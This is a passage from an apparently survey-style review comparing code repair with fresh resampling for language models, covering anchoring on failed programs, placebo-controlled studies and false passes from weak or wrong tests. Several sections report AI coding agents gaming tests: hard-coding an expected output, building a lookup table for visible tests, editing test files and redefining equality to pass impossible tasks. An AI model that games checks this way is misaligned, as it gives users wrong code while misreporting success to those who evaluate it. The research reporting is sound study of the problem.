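A planted bug is a small flaw in an otherwise correct program, so a careful reader can often spot it. A model's failed attempt may instead come from misunderstanding the task, and another model that shares the misunderstanding will not notice the error. Test output could then help by showing what the task requires as well as where the fault is. With test output, the three models repaired these failed attempts about as often as they solved the original tasks from scratch (47% to 48%). Repair and resampling would therefore be about equally effective on such programs even with good feedback, and resampling would be much better without test output.

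*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) separates missing information from poor reasoning more directly, though its feedback is a set of findings about broken rules, not test output. It tested Claude models on repairing defects in proposed code changes. When the code itself revealed the defect, the models repaired it without the findings in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. When a change broke an architectural rule that the code didn't reveal, they succeeded in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs without the findings, but in 35 to 45 with them. The models could therefore make most of the repairs once they knew what was wrong. However, the findings reduced Claude Haiku's successes on defects visible in the code from 15 of 15 runs to 11.

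*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that newer models still miss useful diagnoses. Its software, FORECAST, computes a diagnosis without using a language model. It runs the failing tests and related passing tests, and records which branches the program takes, which conditions hold and what values the variables have. It then selects up to ten facts that best separate the failing runs from the passing ones, and lists them in the order they occur. For example, if a subtraction function adds by mistake, the list would trace how a subtraction reaches the faulty function while a passing addition does not.

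Smytzek and colleagues added these lists to the 300 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite and gave them to five coding agents. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents fixed an average of 70.9% of the bugs, up from 48.5% without the lists. With Qwen3.5 27B, the average rose from 31.2% to 56.1%. They then tested which parts of the diagnosis mattered, using Qwen3.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that works through shell commands. The table shows how many of the 300 bugs it fixed. The first and seventh rows are averages of three runs.

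| Added to the bug report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 |
| Diagnosis of a different bug in the same project | 119 |
| Locations from the diagnosis, without the facts | 125 |
| Ten most suspicious functions, by a standard method | 126 |
| Failing tests and their output | 150 |
| Facts from the diagnosis in random order | 150 |
| Full diagnosis | 198 |
| Full diagnosis, failing tests and their output | 234 |

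A diagnosis of a different bug is a good placebo control because it has the same form and about the same length as the real one. This placebo made no difference, so the gain from the real diagnosis must come from its information about the failure. Test output alone provided 40% of that gain. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, probably because the test output shows the expected result and the diagnosis shows how the program missed it.

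The locations alone, without information about what had happened there, provided only 9% of the gain. This counts against the information argument, which holds that feedback is better the more it reveals about the faulty line. For 45% of the bugs, the diagnosis included nothing from the files that the developers changed to fix the bug, yet the agents still fixed 21 to 23 percentage points more of those bugs with the diagnosis than without it. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) also found that location is rarely the main obstacle. Looking in the wrong place explained less than 8% of the failures of the strongest models it tested, while errors of strategy and logic explained up to 40%.

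Access to the tests doesn't guarantee a good diagnosis either. RepairAgent, another of the five agents, could run the failing tests as it worked, yet it gained the most from FORECAST. With Qwen3.5, it fixed 50 bugs without the diagnosis and 170 with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 27B are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may learn more from the tests on their own.

These results depend on having a test that reproduces the bug. FORECAST used the developers' own tests, which coding agents normally cannot see and which were also used to judge the repairs. It took a median of 40 minutes of machine time per bug. The experiment did not include resampling, but its results allow a rough comparison. With Haiku 4.5, the five agents between them fixed 75.3% of the bugs without a diagnosis, only slightly more than the 70.9% a single agent fixed on average with a diagnosis. With Qwen3.5,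 the figures were 60.0% and 56.1%. The diagnosis helped nearly as much as four extra attempts by different agents, even assuming the user could always tell which attempt had succeeded.

An accurate account of a failure doesn't help a model that lacks the knowledge to act on it. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) studied statistical programs that ran and passed their unit tests but described the data badly. Feedback that measured how the program failed to fit the data led to a repair rate 13 points higher than did a review by a separate language model that had seen the program and a summary of the data. More specific feedback helped the stronger models further but couldn't make up for the statistical knowledge weaker ones lacked.

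## Why seeing the failed program can hurt

For small models, the failed program in a repair prompt can by itself make the next attempt worse. Researchers measure this harm with a placebo control, which reports a failure without describing it. For the function `all_far_apart`, a placebo prompt might read:

```
Write a function all_far_apart(numbers, threshold) that returns
True when no two numbers in the list are closer than the threshold.

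The program below is incorrect.
[the failed program]

Write a corrected program.
```

A real repair prompt adds the failing input and the expected and actual outputs. A fresh prompt contains only the first sentence. If all three prompts get the same number of retries, comparing their success rates separates three effects. The gain from a single program to fresh samples is the effect of more attempts. The change from fresh samples to the placebo is the effect of seeing the failed program and being told it is wrong. The change from the placebo to real feedback is the effect of the facts about the failure.

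### Four kinds of retry

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Yuvraj Verma applied this design to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open family of coding models. The tasks were the 378 short Python problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model first wrote one program per task at temperature 0. If that program failed, the model had up to eight retries at temperature 0.8, raised so that fresh samples would differ. The retries used a fresh prompt, a placebo, feedback (a failing input with the expected and actual outputs), or feedback with an instruction to first reflect on the failure in writing.

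The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | First program | Resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Feedback and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Fresh samples raised the 1.5B model's score by 18.3 points over a single program, while feedback raised it by only 12.2. Of the 164 tasks that the model failed at first, resampling solved 69 and each of the other methods, including the placebo, solved 46. The test output therefore made up none of the gap between the placebo and resampling.

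Seeing the failed program lowered the 3B model's score by 6.9 points. The facts recovered 2.6 of those points, a gain that was not statistically significant. The losses from the placebo were significant for both of these models. At 7B, resampling solved only four more tasks than feedback, which is effectively a tie.

Verma also checked whether compression or Qwen's training data explained the penalty. The main runs used models compressed to about 4 bits per weight, which might weaken their ability to use a long prompt. At full precision, the 1.5B model did 6.3 points worse with feedback than with resampling, compared with 6.1 when compressed. To test the role of training data, Verma repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, which comes from a different developer. The placebo lowered the 1.3B version's score by 13.8 points and the 6.7B version's by 4.5, and both drops were significant.

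### Near copies of the failed program

Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring, a model's tendency to produce a near copy of the failed program. Verma measured the textual similarity between each attempt and the previous one, using a score that equals 1 for identical programs. Depending on the model, 33–68% of retries scored above 0.95 when the prompt included the failed program, compared with 2–14% with fresh prompts.

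A high score can mean that the model is stuck or that its repair is precise, since a correct repair that changes a single comparison sign in a long program also scores above 0.95. The evidence that near copies do harm is their link to lower success rates, which is imperfect. Average similarity rose by a similar amount at every model size (0.30 to 0.38), although the penalty almost vanished at 7B. Verma suggests that a stronger model's failed program is a better starting point, so staying close to it does less harm. This is plausible, but Verma did not test it directly by giving a small model the failed programs of a larger one.

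Written reflection makes the models copy their failed programs somewhat less. Compared with feedback alone, it lowered average similarity by 0.04 to 0.12 and cut the share of near copies by roughly a third. As a result, the 3B model solved three more tasks and the 7B model seven more. The 1.5B model solved no more tasks, even though its average similarity fell by 0.11, so copying is probably not its only problem. Reflection also uses far more tokens than resampling, yet compared with resampling it solved only three more tasks at 7B and 23 fewer at 1.5B.

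Verma concludes that the harm comes specifically from the model's own failed attempt, rather than from any extra code in the prompt distracting a small model. To test this, Verma put two of the model's own correct solutions to other tasks before the original request, chosen either at random or by how well their words matched the new task. First-attempt scores changed by between −2.4 and +1.9 points, and none of the changes was significant.

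That conclusion goes a little too far. The examples affected one attempt at every task, while the repair penalty accumulates over eight retries of the tasks that failed, so a small loss per attempt could go unnoticed with the examples but matter in repair. Unlike the failed program, the examples were also correct and solved other problems. Showing the model a wrong program that a different model wrote for the same task would test whether it matters who made the mistake.

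### Tasks that had already failed eight times

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, studied even smaller models on harder cases. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, and the tasks came from MBPP+ and HumanEval+. İşcan used 290 task-model pairs for which eight earlier samples had all failed the visible tests. For each pair, the model made four attempts with each kind of prompt at temperature 0.8. A pair counted as solved only if one program passed both the visible tests and a set of hidden ones.

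Prompts with code showed the failed program that had passed the largest number of visible tests so far. The real feedback listed up to six test cases that this program failed. The placebo replaced these test cases with the same number of generic reminders about requirements, which made the two prompts almost equal in length (1,483 and 1,476 characters on average).

| Added to the task description | Pairs solved, of 290 |
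|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh sample) | 26 |
| Failed program | 8 |
| Failed program and generic reminders (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program and failed test cases | 26 |
| Failed test cases only | 15 |
| Only a notice of failure and a request for a different solution | 23 |

Adding only the failed program to the prompt gave the worst result. Resampling solved 25 pairs that this prompt didn't, and the prompt solved 7 that resampling didn't, for a net loss of 18 from adding the program. All the prompts with code also said that the solution had failed and asked for a different one. The last row of the table, which İşcan added in a follow-up, shows that this instruction explains little of the loss.

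Adding the failed test cases recovered the 18 pairs, but only tied with resampling. The two methods solved only six of the same pairs, and each solved 20 that the other missed. This isn't strong evidence that the methods suit different tasks, because successes were so rare that two runs of resampling would probably also have overlapped only partly.

Prompts with the failed test cases but not the program led to 15 solved pairs, 11 fewer than fresh samples. A gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eleven. If the gap is real, anchoring on code can't be the full explanation, because these prompts contained no code to copy. The prompt with the bare program was about three times as long as the fresh prompt, and İşcan did not test a prompt with irrelevant code of the same length. İşcan did not measure copying, and lists anchoring, distraction and prompt length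 as possible explanations.

Whether seeing the failed program helps seems to depend on how good that program is. For 159 pairs, the best earlier program had passed no visible test, and the prompt with code and test cases solved 8 fewer of them than resampling. For 109 pairs, the best program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, and the same prompt solved 10 more than resampling. İşcan noticed this split only after seeing the results and therefore tested it in a second run, with new attempts on 69 of the 109 pairs.

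In the second run, code with test cases again did better than resampling, by 6 pairs. İşcan records this as a failure to replicate because it isn't statistically significant, but the advantage per pair is almost the same as before (8.7 and 9.2 percentage points). The benefit of the facts did disappear, since the placebo solved only one pair fewer than the real test cases, and so 5 more near misses than resampling. Going by these small numbers, a failed program helps when it is almost right and hurts when it is far off, with or without test output. That fits Verma's explanation of the 7B result, and Olausson and colleagues' finding that some failed programs were easy to repair while others for the same task never led to a passing repair.

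### Whether real facts beat a placebo

İşcan and Verma reach different conclusions about whether the facts in the feedback help. In İşcan's main sample, real test cases beat generic reminders by 26 pairs to 11, but Verma found no significant difference between feedback and placebo in any model.

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies include Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on MBPP+. There, İşcan's real test cases solved 6 of 47 pairs and the placebo 2, while in Verma's study each solved 46 of 164 failed tasks. Three differences in design might explain it:

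- **Task selection:** Verma retried every task whose first program failed, including many that another sample would solve easily. İşcan removed those tasks by requiring eight failed samples.
- **Amount of information:** İşcan's prompts listed up to six failed test cases, and Verma's described one.
- **Form of the placebo:** İşcan's placebo was as long as the real feedback. Verma's was only a short notice, so if longer prompts harm small models, that harm would hide part of the benefit of the facts.

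Neither author varied these one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown.

The two sets of results are also closer than the conclusions drawn from them. Including the replications, Verma compared feedback with the placebo in six configurations, and feedback led by 0.0, 0.8, 1.6, 1.6, 2.4 and 2.6 points. A small benefit that each experiment was too weak to detect would produce this pattern. İşcan's positive result is fragile. On 60 other pairs, two more were solved with the placebo than with the real test cases, and in the second run on near misses the real test cases led by only one pair. A richer version of the feedback, which described what the program had returned, also beat its placebo by one.

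İşcan's *Form, Not Content?* (2026) provides weaker evidence against giving the model facts about earlier failures. On 40 hard tasks, a 1.5B model solved 10 with prompts based on error patterns learned from earlier failures, 12 with prompts of the same form but without that content, and 7 with no intervention. These differences could easily be due to chance. The study also scored programs only on visible tests, and a learned error pattern is less specific than a failed test case.

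So the facts probably help small models a little once the failed program is in the prompt, and may help more on hard tasks. Feedback didn't significantly beat resampling in either author's main experiment. But Smytzek and colleagues' coding agents gained far more from a correct diagnosis than from a placebo. Those agents used much stronger models and received much more detailed diagnoses, so the weak effect of facts in these two studies doesn't show that execution feedback is weak in general.

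### Does the penalty fade with capability?

Verma reports that the penalty for seeing the failed program shrinks as the model's first attempts improve, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation is based on six data points, two of which are the same model at different precisions, and Verma presents it as descriptive support, not as a law.

Part of the correlation also comes from how Verma measures the penalty. It is calculated over all 378 tasks, but only tasks that fail at first can contribute to it, so a model that passes more tasks at the start has fewer that can add to the penalty. The last column below divides the penalty by the number of failed tasks to correct for this.

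| Model | First program passes (%) | Penalty over all tasks (points) | Tasks lost per 100 failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1 | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, full precision | 56.1 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, compressed | 56.6 | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8 | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9 | 1.9 | 6 |

With this correction, the correlation falls to about 0.6, which can't be distinguished from chance with only six points. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B's first-attempt score is three times that of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, but the penalty per failed task is the same. Only the two models with about 7 billion parameters provide evidence that the penalty shrinks as models get stronger. The results of *How Many Tries Does It Take?* fit this pattern, since repair did worse than resampling for an 8B model but not for three stronger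 ones. That comparison had no placebo, so it can't show whether the stronger models were harmed less by the failed code or made better use of the error message.

Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, compared targeted edits with fresh samples on models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. For the targeted edits, software removed the lines of each failed program most closely associated with failing tests, and the model filled the gap. A placebo removed the same number of lines elsewhere in the program. Over 177 failed programs from three models, with 16 attempts each, fresh samples solved 40 that the targeted edits missed, while the targeted edits solved 3 that fresh samples missed. The targeted edits did better than the placebo overall, but the difference was not significant for any single model.

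In 48.9% of the targeted edits, the model wrote back exactly the code that the software had removed. Fresh samples reproduced the failed program only 10.2% of the time. Copying accounts for about half of the difference in success. Overall, fresh samples succeeded 10.1% of the time and targeted edits 4.3%. Among attempts that changed the program, the rates were 11.3% and 8.5%. When Jha widened the typical gap in the code from one line to five, exact copies fell below 5%, but fresh samples still did better.

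A model with 32 billion parameters can therefore still reproduce its own mistakes. But this experiment is a poor test of ordinary repair, because the prompt didn't describe the failure and the model couldn't change anything outside the gap, so it couldn't switch to a different algorithm. The effect also varied between models of similar size. Mistral-Small-24B, which Jha tested separately, did far worse with targeted edits; fresh samples solved every program that the edits solved, plus 25 more. Gemma-4-26B showed no clear loss.

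### Wrong drafts and larger models

Experiments on reasoning come closer to ordinary repair, because the model sees a complete wrong answer and is free to start over. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong drafts and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. The drafts came from a few open models, so most of the 11 read mistakes they hadn't made. This suggests a wrong answer to the same question can do harm even if a different model wrote it.

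The losses were large for open models. When given one wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on a set of competition math problems. On a code-reading test, where the model must find an input that makes a program return a given output, Qwen3-32B fell from 75.8% to 54.9% and GPT-OSS-120B from 89.2% to 81.0%. Stronger proprietary models lost much less. Over four sets of competition problems, GPT-5's scores changed by −6.3 to +1.2 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by −3.8 to 0. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, and Cheng and colleagues didn't run these two models on the code-reading test.

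The number of parameters seems to matter less than other kinds of capability. On one of the mathematics sets, Qwen3-32B lost 24 points and Qwen3-8B lost 25. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that larger models without a reasoning mode were, if anything, more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode removed the effect. But the effect remained in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where the Qwen3 models also reasoned at length, so reasoning may protect a model on a long series of simple steps but not on hard problems.

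A model that reliably solves a problem may still fail when it can see earlier wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how often models solved each of a set of spatial puzzles with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, the two success rates were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.13. The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the puzzles it solved reliably without wrong answers mostly stayed easy with them.

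Labelling a draft as wrong didn't remove the harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. This matters for code repair because a failed test provides that label. They also checked whether the model copied a draft's structure as well as its text, using a puzzle in which it combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be represented as a tree, and they measured the difference between two solutions by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one.

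A structural measure may be necessary for large coding models, because they often don't make near copies. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tested models on programs with planted bugs and told them to change as little as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex produced passing programs 76% of the time, but only about 40% of its edits counted as necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar pass rate, and 72% of its edits were necessary. Verma's text score would rate a model that rewrites most of a program as barely anchored, even if it kept the same wrong algorithm. The benchmark can't measure how often models keep a wrong algorithm, because a planted bug leaves the original algorithm mostly intact.

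The case against showing a model its failed program is therefore good for models with up to about 3 billion parameters on short Python problems, but weak for the models now used as coding agents. For those, the reasoning experiments suggest that a smaller penalty is more likely than no penalty. None of these studies tested Verma's four kinds of retry on a current large model with its own failed programs, using tasks hard enough that it still fails many of them, which would settle the matter.

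## When the tests are incomplete or wrong

Repair and resampling both stop at the first program that passes the tests. That program may be wrong if the tests are incomplete, and it must be wrong if a test contradicts the specification.

The broken version of `all_far_apart` fails only one of its two visible tests, the one with the list [1.0, 2.0, 3.0]. A model can make it pass both by adding two lines:

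```python
def all_far_apart(numbers, threshold):
    if numbers == [1.0, 2.0, 3.0]:
        return True
    for a in numbers:
        for b in numbers:
            if abs(a - b) < threshold:
                return False
    return True
```

The new lines return the expected answer for that one list and leave the bug in place. Writing them doesn't require understanding the bug, because the prompt contains the expected output.

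A fresh sample can also pass by luck. A program that compares each number only with its neighbours passes both tests, because the close pair in the second test (2.8 and 3.0) is adjacent. But it wrongly returns False for [1.0, 5.0, 1.1] with a threshold of 0.5.

### How often an accepted program is correct

Suppose each fresh sample is correct with probability p, and is wrong but passes the tests with probability q. Suppose also that every correct program passes. If the user draws samples until one passes, the chance that it is correct is

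p + (1 − p − q)p + (1 − p − q)²p + … = p / (p + q).

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't change this fraction.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, gives realistic values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It classes 58% of the tasks as easy, and the model's programs for these are correct 87% of the time. On the remaining hard tasks, its programs are correct 13% of the time. About a quarter of the wrong programs pass the original HumanEval tests. On easy tasks q is therefore 0.13 × 0.25 ≈ 0.03, and 96% of accepted programs are correct. On hard tasks q is 0.87 × 0.25 ≈ 0.22, and only 37% of accepted programs are correct.

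The table applies these values to the whole set of tasks.

| Samples allowed | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% |

Later samples are less trustworthy because most of the tasks that reach them are hard. The third sample adds 3 percentage points of correct programs and 4 of wrong ones. If a wrong program does the user as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two samples, even if sampling is free.

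Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern when they drew 200 samples per task and checked the accepted programs with a much larger test suite. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When wrong programs did less harm, it was worth drawing many more samples from the Code Llama models. Weaker models also had more false passes, and some could not match a single GPT-4o sample however many programs they generated.

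Much of this effect came from tasks with poor tests, so improving the tests can help more than drawing more samples. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied programs that models had updated after a software library changed. When one edge-case input was added to the tests, the share of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs that passed fell from 52% to 11%, and no correct program was rejected. For GPT-5.6-luna, the share fell less, from 71% to 48%. Both results rest on a few dozen wrong programs. A cut in the same proportion as gpt-oss-20b's would raise the 37% figure for Llama's hard tasks to 73%.

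### False passes after repair

The formula also applies to a single repair, with its own values of p and q. Test output can raise both, because it helps the model find the bug but also gives it an answer to copy.

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured false passes before and after repair on 449 bug reports. The reports came without tests, so a model wrote one for each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patches passed the model-written tests for 229 bugs, but 50 of these patches (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. A repair loop then ran on the other 220 bugs for up to 15 rounds. It produced 22 more patches that passed the model-written tests, of which 14 (64%) failed the hidden ones. The other eight passed both, but one was for a bug that had already been fixed, and the loop broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five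 bugs.

The jump from 22% to 64% doesn't prove that the model fitted its patches to the tests. In the Llama example, which involves no repair, the share of accepted programs that are wrong also rises, from 16% on the first sample to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. Ahmed and colleagues didn't draw fresh patches for the same 220 bugs, so they can't tell how much of the jump comes from fitting to the tests. When they told the model only whether its patch had passed, so that it could no longer copy an expected value, 8 of the 14 patches that then passed were wrong, nearly the same share. Hard bugs and faulty tests therefore probably explain much of the problem. When the loop used the benchmark's own tests instead, only 13 of 223 passing patches (6%) broke other features.

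Zheng and colleagues scored their CodeContests comparison on private tests, and repair still beat resampling for two of the three models. So false passes are not a reason to reject repair in general.

Repair also can't fix a fault that no visible test exposes. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one. In one set of 55 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first program always passed all the visible tests, so the repair loop never started, although five of the programs were wrong.

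### Visible and hidden scores on large programs

Visible tests can miss more in larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 systems, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check them in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones with each of three search methods. More search steps didn't reliably close the gap. None of the three methods was plain resampling, so the study doesn't show whether independent attempts would have done better.

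In one run, an agent wrote a 7,900-line C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table containing the correct output for each visible test program. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search software selected it for its higher visible score. A resampling system that picks the program with the best visible score would make the same choice.

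Such exploits were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately, and the features failed when a test combined them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that a program that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones may simply be wrong, rather than an attempt to exploit the tests. *OWE-Bench* (2026) adds that the hidden tests may just be harder, and where it can, it compares the gap between agents' visible and hidden results with the same gap for reference designs.

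When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents additional tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Tests can also reject correct programs. If only a fraction c of correct programs pass, the chance that an accepted program is correct becomes cp / (cp + q). A single wrong expected output makes c zero, so every accepted program is wrong, however many more the model repairs or samples.

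Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks deliberately for *ImpossibleBench*. They changed one expected value in a test file, or added a check that contradicted an existing one, and told the models to stop and report faulty tests. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with contradictory checks. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a changed value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised the test input, returned a different answer on the second call, or redefined equality so that a comparison always succeeded.

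When the models could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failed tests, their average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on tasks with contradictory tests. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the feedback is worthwhile unless more than three in eight tasks have contradictory tests. That is a high threshold, so this result is only a weak argument against repair. Zhong and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the tasks with contradictory tests a second independent run would have passed.

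Other changes had larger effects. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory checks, the strictest of four prompts cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%, though o3 still passed 33%. On the SWE-bench version, letting the model abandon a faulty task cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them and preserved ordinary performance, but the models could still write special cases into the program.

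Newer models vary widely in how often they pass impossible tasks. *Aleval: Do Language Models Lie About Reward Hacking*, a forum post, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 95 of 103 impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed about four. Gemini always admitted doing so, which suggests that it misunderstood the task and wasn't trying to deceive. Notes from earlier work can also raise a model's cheating rate. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) first had models update outdated tests for correct programs and keep notes on the work. With these notes, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks rose from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5's barely changed. All the SWE-bench rates are somewhat uncertain, because *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found broken test files in 54 of the 348 tasks with a changed value and 66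 of the 348 with contradictory checks.

Ordinary benchmarks have a milder form of the problem. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a panel of model judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks for tests that require something the specification doesn't mention. A model that sees the output of such a test can learn the missing requirement, while a model sampling a new program without that output has to guess it. An experiment that uses these tests as feedback for repair therefore gives repair an advantage it would lose if the user had no such tests.

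### Tests that the model writes itself

Many programming tasks come without tests, so the model has to write its own. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that when one of these tests fails, the fault may lie in the test rather than the program. In 2023, many correct programs failed the tests that Reflexion wrote for itself.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write ten tests per problem. On HumanEval and MBPP, 77% to 90% of the expected outputs were correct, but only 44% to 59% of the test suites had no errors. If a tenth of the outputs were wrong at random, only about a third of the suites would have no errors, so the errors must cluster on certain problems. A model probably gets several tests wrong when it misreads the problem, and it may misread it the same way when it writes the program.

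The table shows scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests, after up to two repairs.

| Model | First program | Repair, correct tests | Repair, own tests | Repair, own tests, verdict only | Repair, trace only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 74.4 |
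| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 82.3 |

Repair helped every model when the tests were correct but hurt every model when the models wrote their own tests. The harm was smaller when the prompt gave only the verdict. A wrong verdict prompts the model to change a correct program, and a wrong expected output also indicates what to change.

Wrong tests do more damage when the first program is usually correct. Suppose 40% of test suites contain an error that makes them reject every correct program, and every wrong program fails. If 90% of first programs are correct, 36% are correct but fail and 10% are wrong and fail, so only 22% of the programs sent for repair need it. If 30% of first programs are correct, 85% of those sent for repair need it. This helps explain why self-written tests did better on the harder LiveCodeBench problems, where verdicts alone raised GPT-4o's score from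 46.0% to 49.1%. Even there, detailed feedback lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 55.8% to 49.3% and also lowered the scores of the two smaller models.

For the last column, Chen, Tao and colleagues ran the program on the model's own test inputs and showed the model the values at each step. They left out the expected output and the verdict, so the model had to judge whether the values made sense. The expected outputs were the least reliable part of the tests (over 90% of the inputs were valid), and leaving them out removed most of the harm. The gains were small, at most 2.6 points on MBPP+ and 1.6 on LiveCodeBench after two repairs. The study didn't test resampling, which might have gained as much. Resampling with the same faulty tests would also reject correct programs, but it would keep wrong expected outputs out of the prompt.

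Models can break a correct program even without a misleading test. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two small models to fix bugs in C++ programs without showing them any tests. Starting from correct programs at temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke a correct version 16% of the time when rewriting the whole file and 29% when making one edit at a time. A user with unreliable tests should therefore keep the original program and not assume the repaired version is better.

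### Better tests for coding agents

In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the quality of generated tests matters for coding agents. One agent writes a test from the bug report without seeing any patch. The software checks that the test fails on the original code, then locks the test. A second agent writes a patch and can revise it up to five times using the test's output. Because the agents are separate, the second can't weaken the test, but both may still misread the report in the same way.

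Both agents use Qwen3.5-35B. Tao and colleagues trained the test writer on examples from a stronger model, then with rewards for valid tests that tell correct patches from wrong ones. A valid test fails on the buggy code and passes on the developers' fix. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the test | Valid tests (%) | Bugs fixed, original repair agent (%) | Bugs fixed, trained repair agent (%) |
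|---|---|---|---|
| No test, first patch only | – | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen before training | 22.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen after training | 62.2 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Benchmark's hidden tests | – | 69.4 | 77.6 |

The untrained model's tests, 22% of which were valid, made both repair agents worse, while the trained model's tests, 62% of which were valid, made both better. The experiment did not include any rates in between, so the point at which tests begin to help could be anywhere in that range.

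A valid test can still cover too little. With GPT-5.6 in both roles, generated tests raised the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, the share rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, whereas feedback from the hidden tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that Pro tasks require more separate behaviours than one generated test usually checks.

The main results include no resampling baseline with the same budget. The 11.4-point gain from the original agent's first patch to the fully trained system reflects both better training and extra computation for tests and revisions, and Tao and colleagues say that the comparison is not matched for compute. The experiment shows that better tests make repair more effective, but not whether repair is a better use of those tests than selecting among several fresh patches.

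## Dividing a budget between new programs and repairs

After each failure, a search method can use the results so far to decide whether the next model call should repair an existing program or write a new one. REx, short for "refine, explore, exploit", makes this decision before every call. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, derived it from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and has to learn which is best while playing.

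### How REx picks the next program

REx treats each failed program as an arm (a slot machine), and pulling the arm means asking the model to repair that program. The reward is 1 if the new program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Each failed repair becomes a new arm, because the model can try to repair it too.

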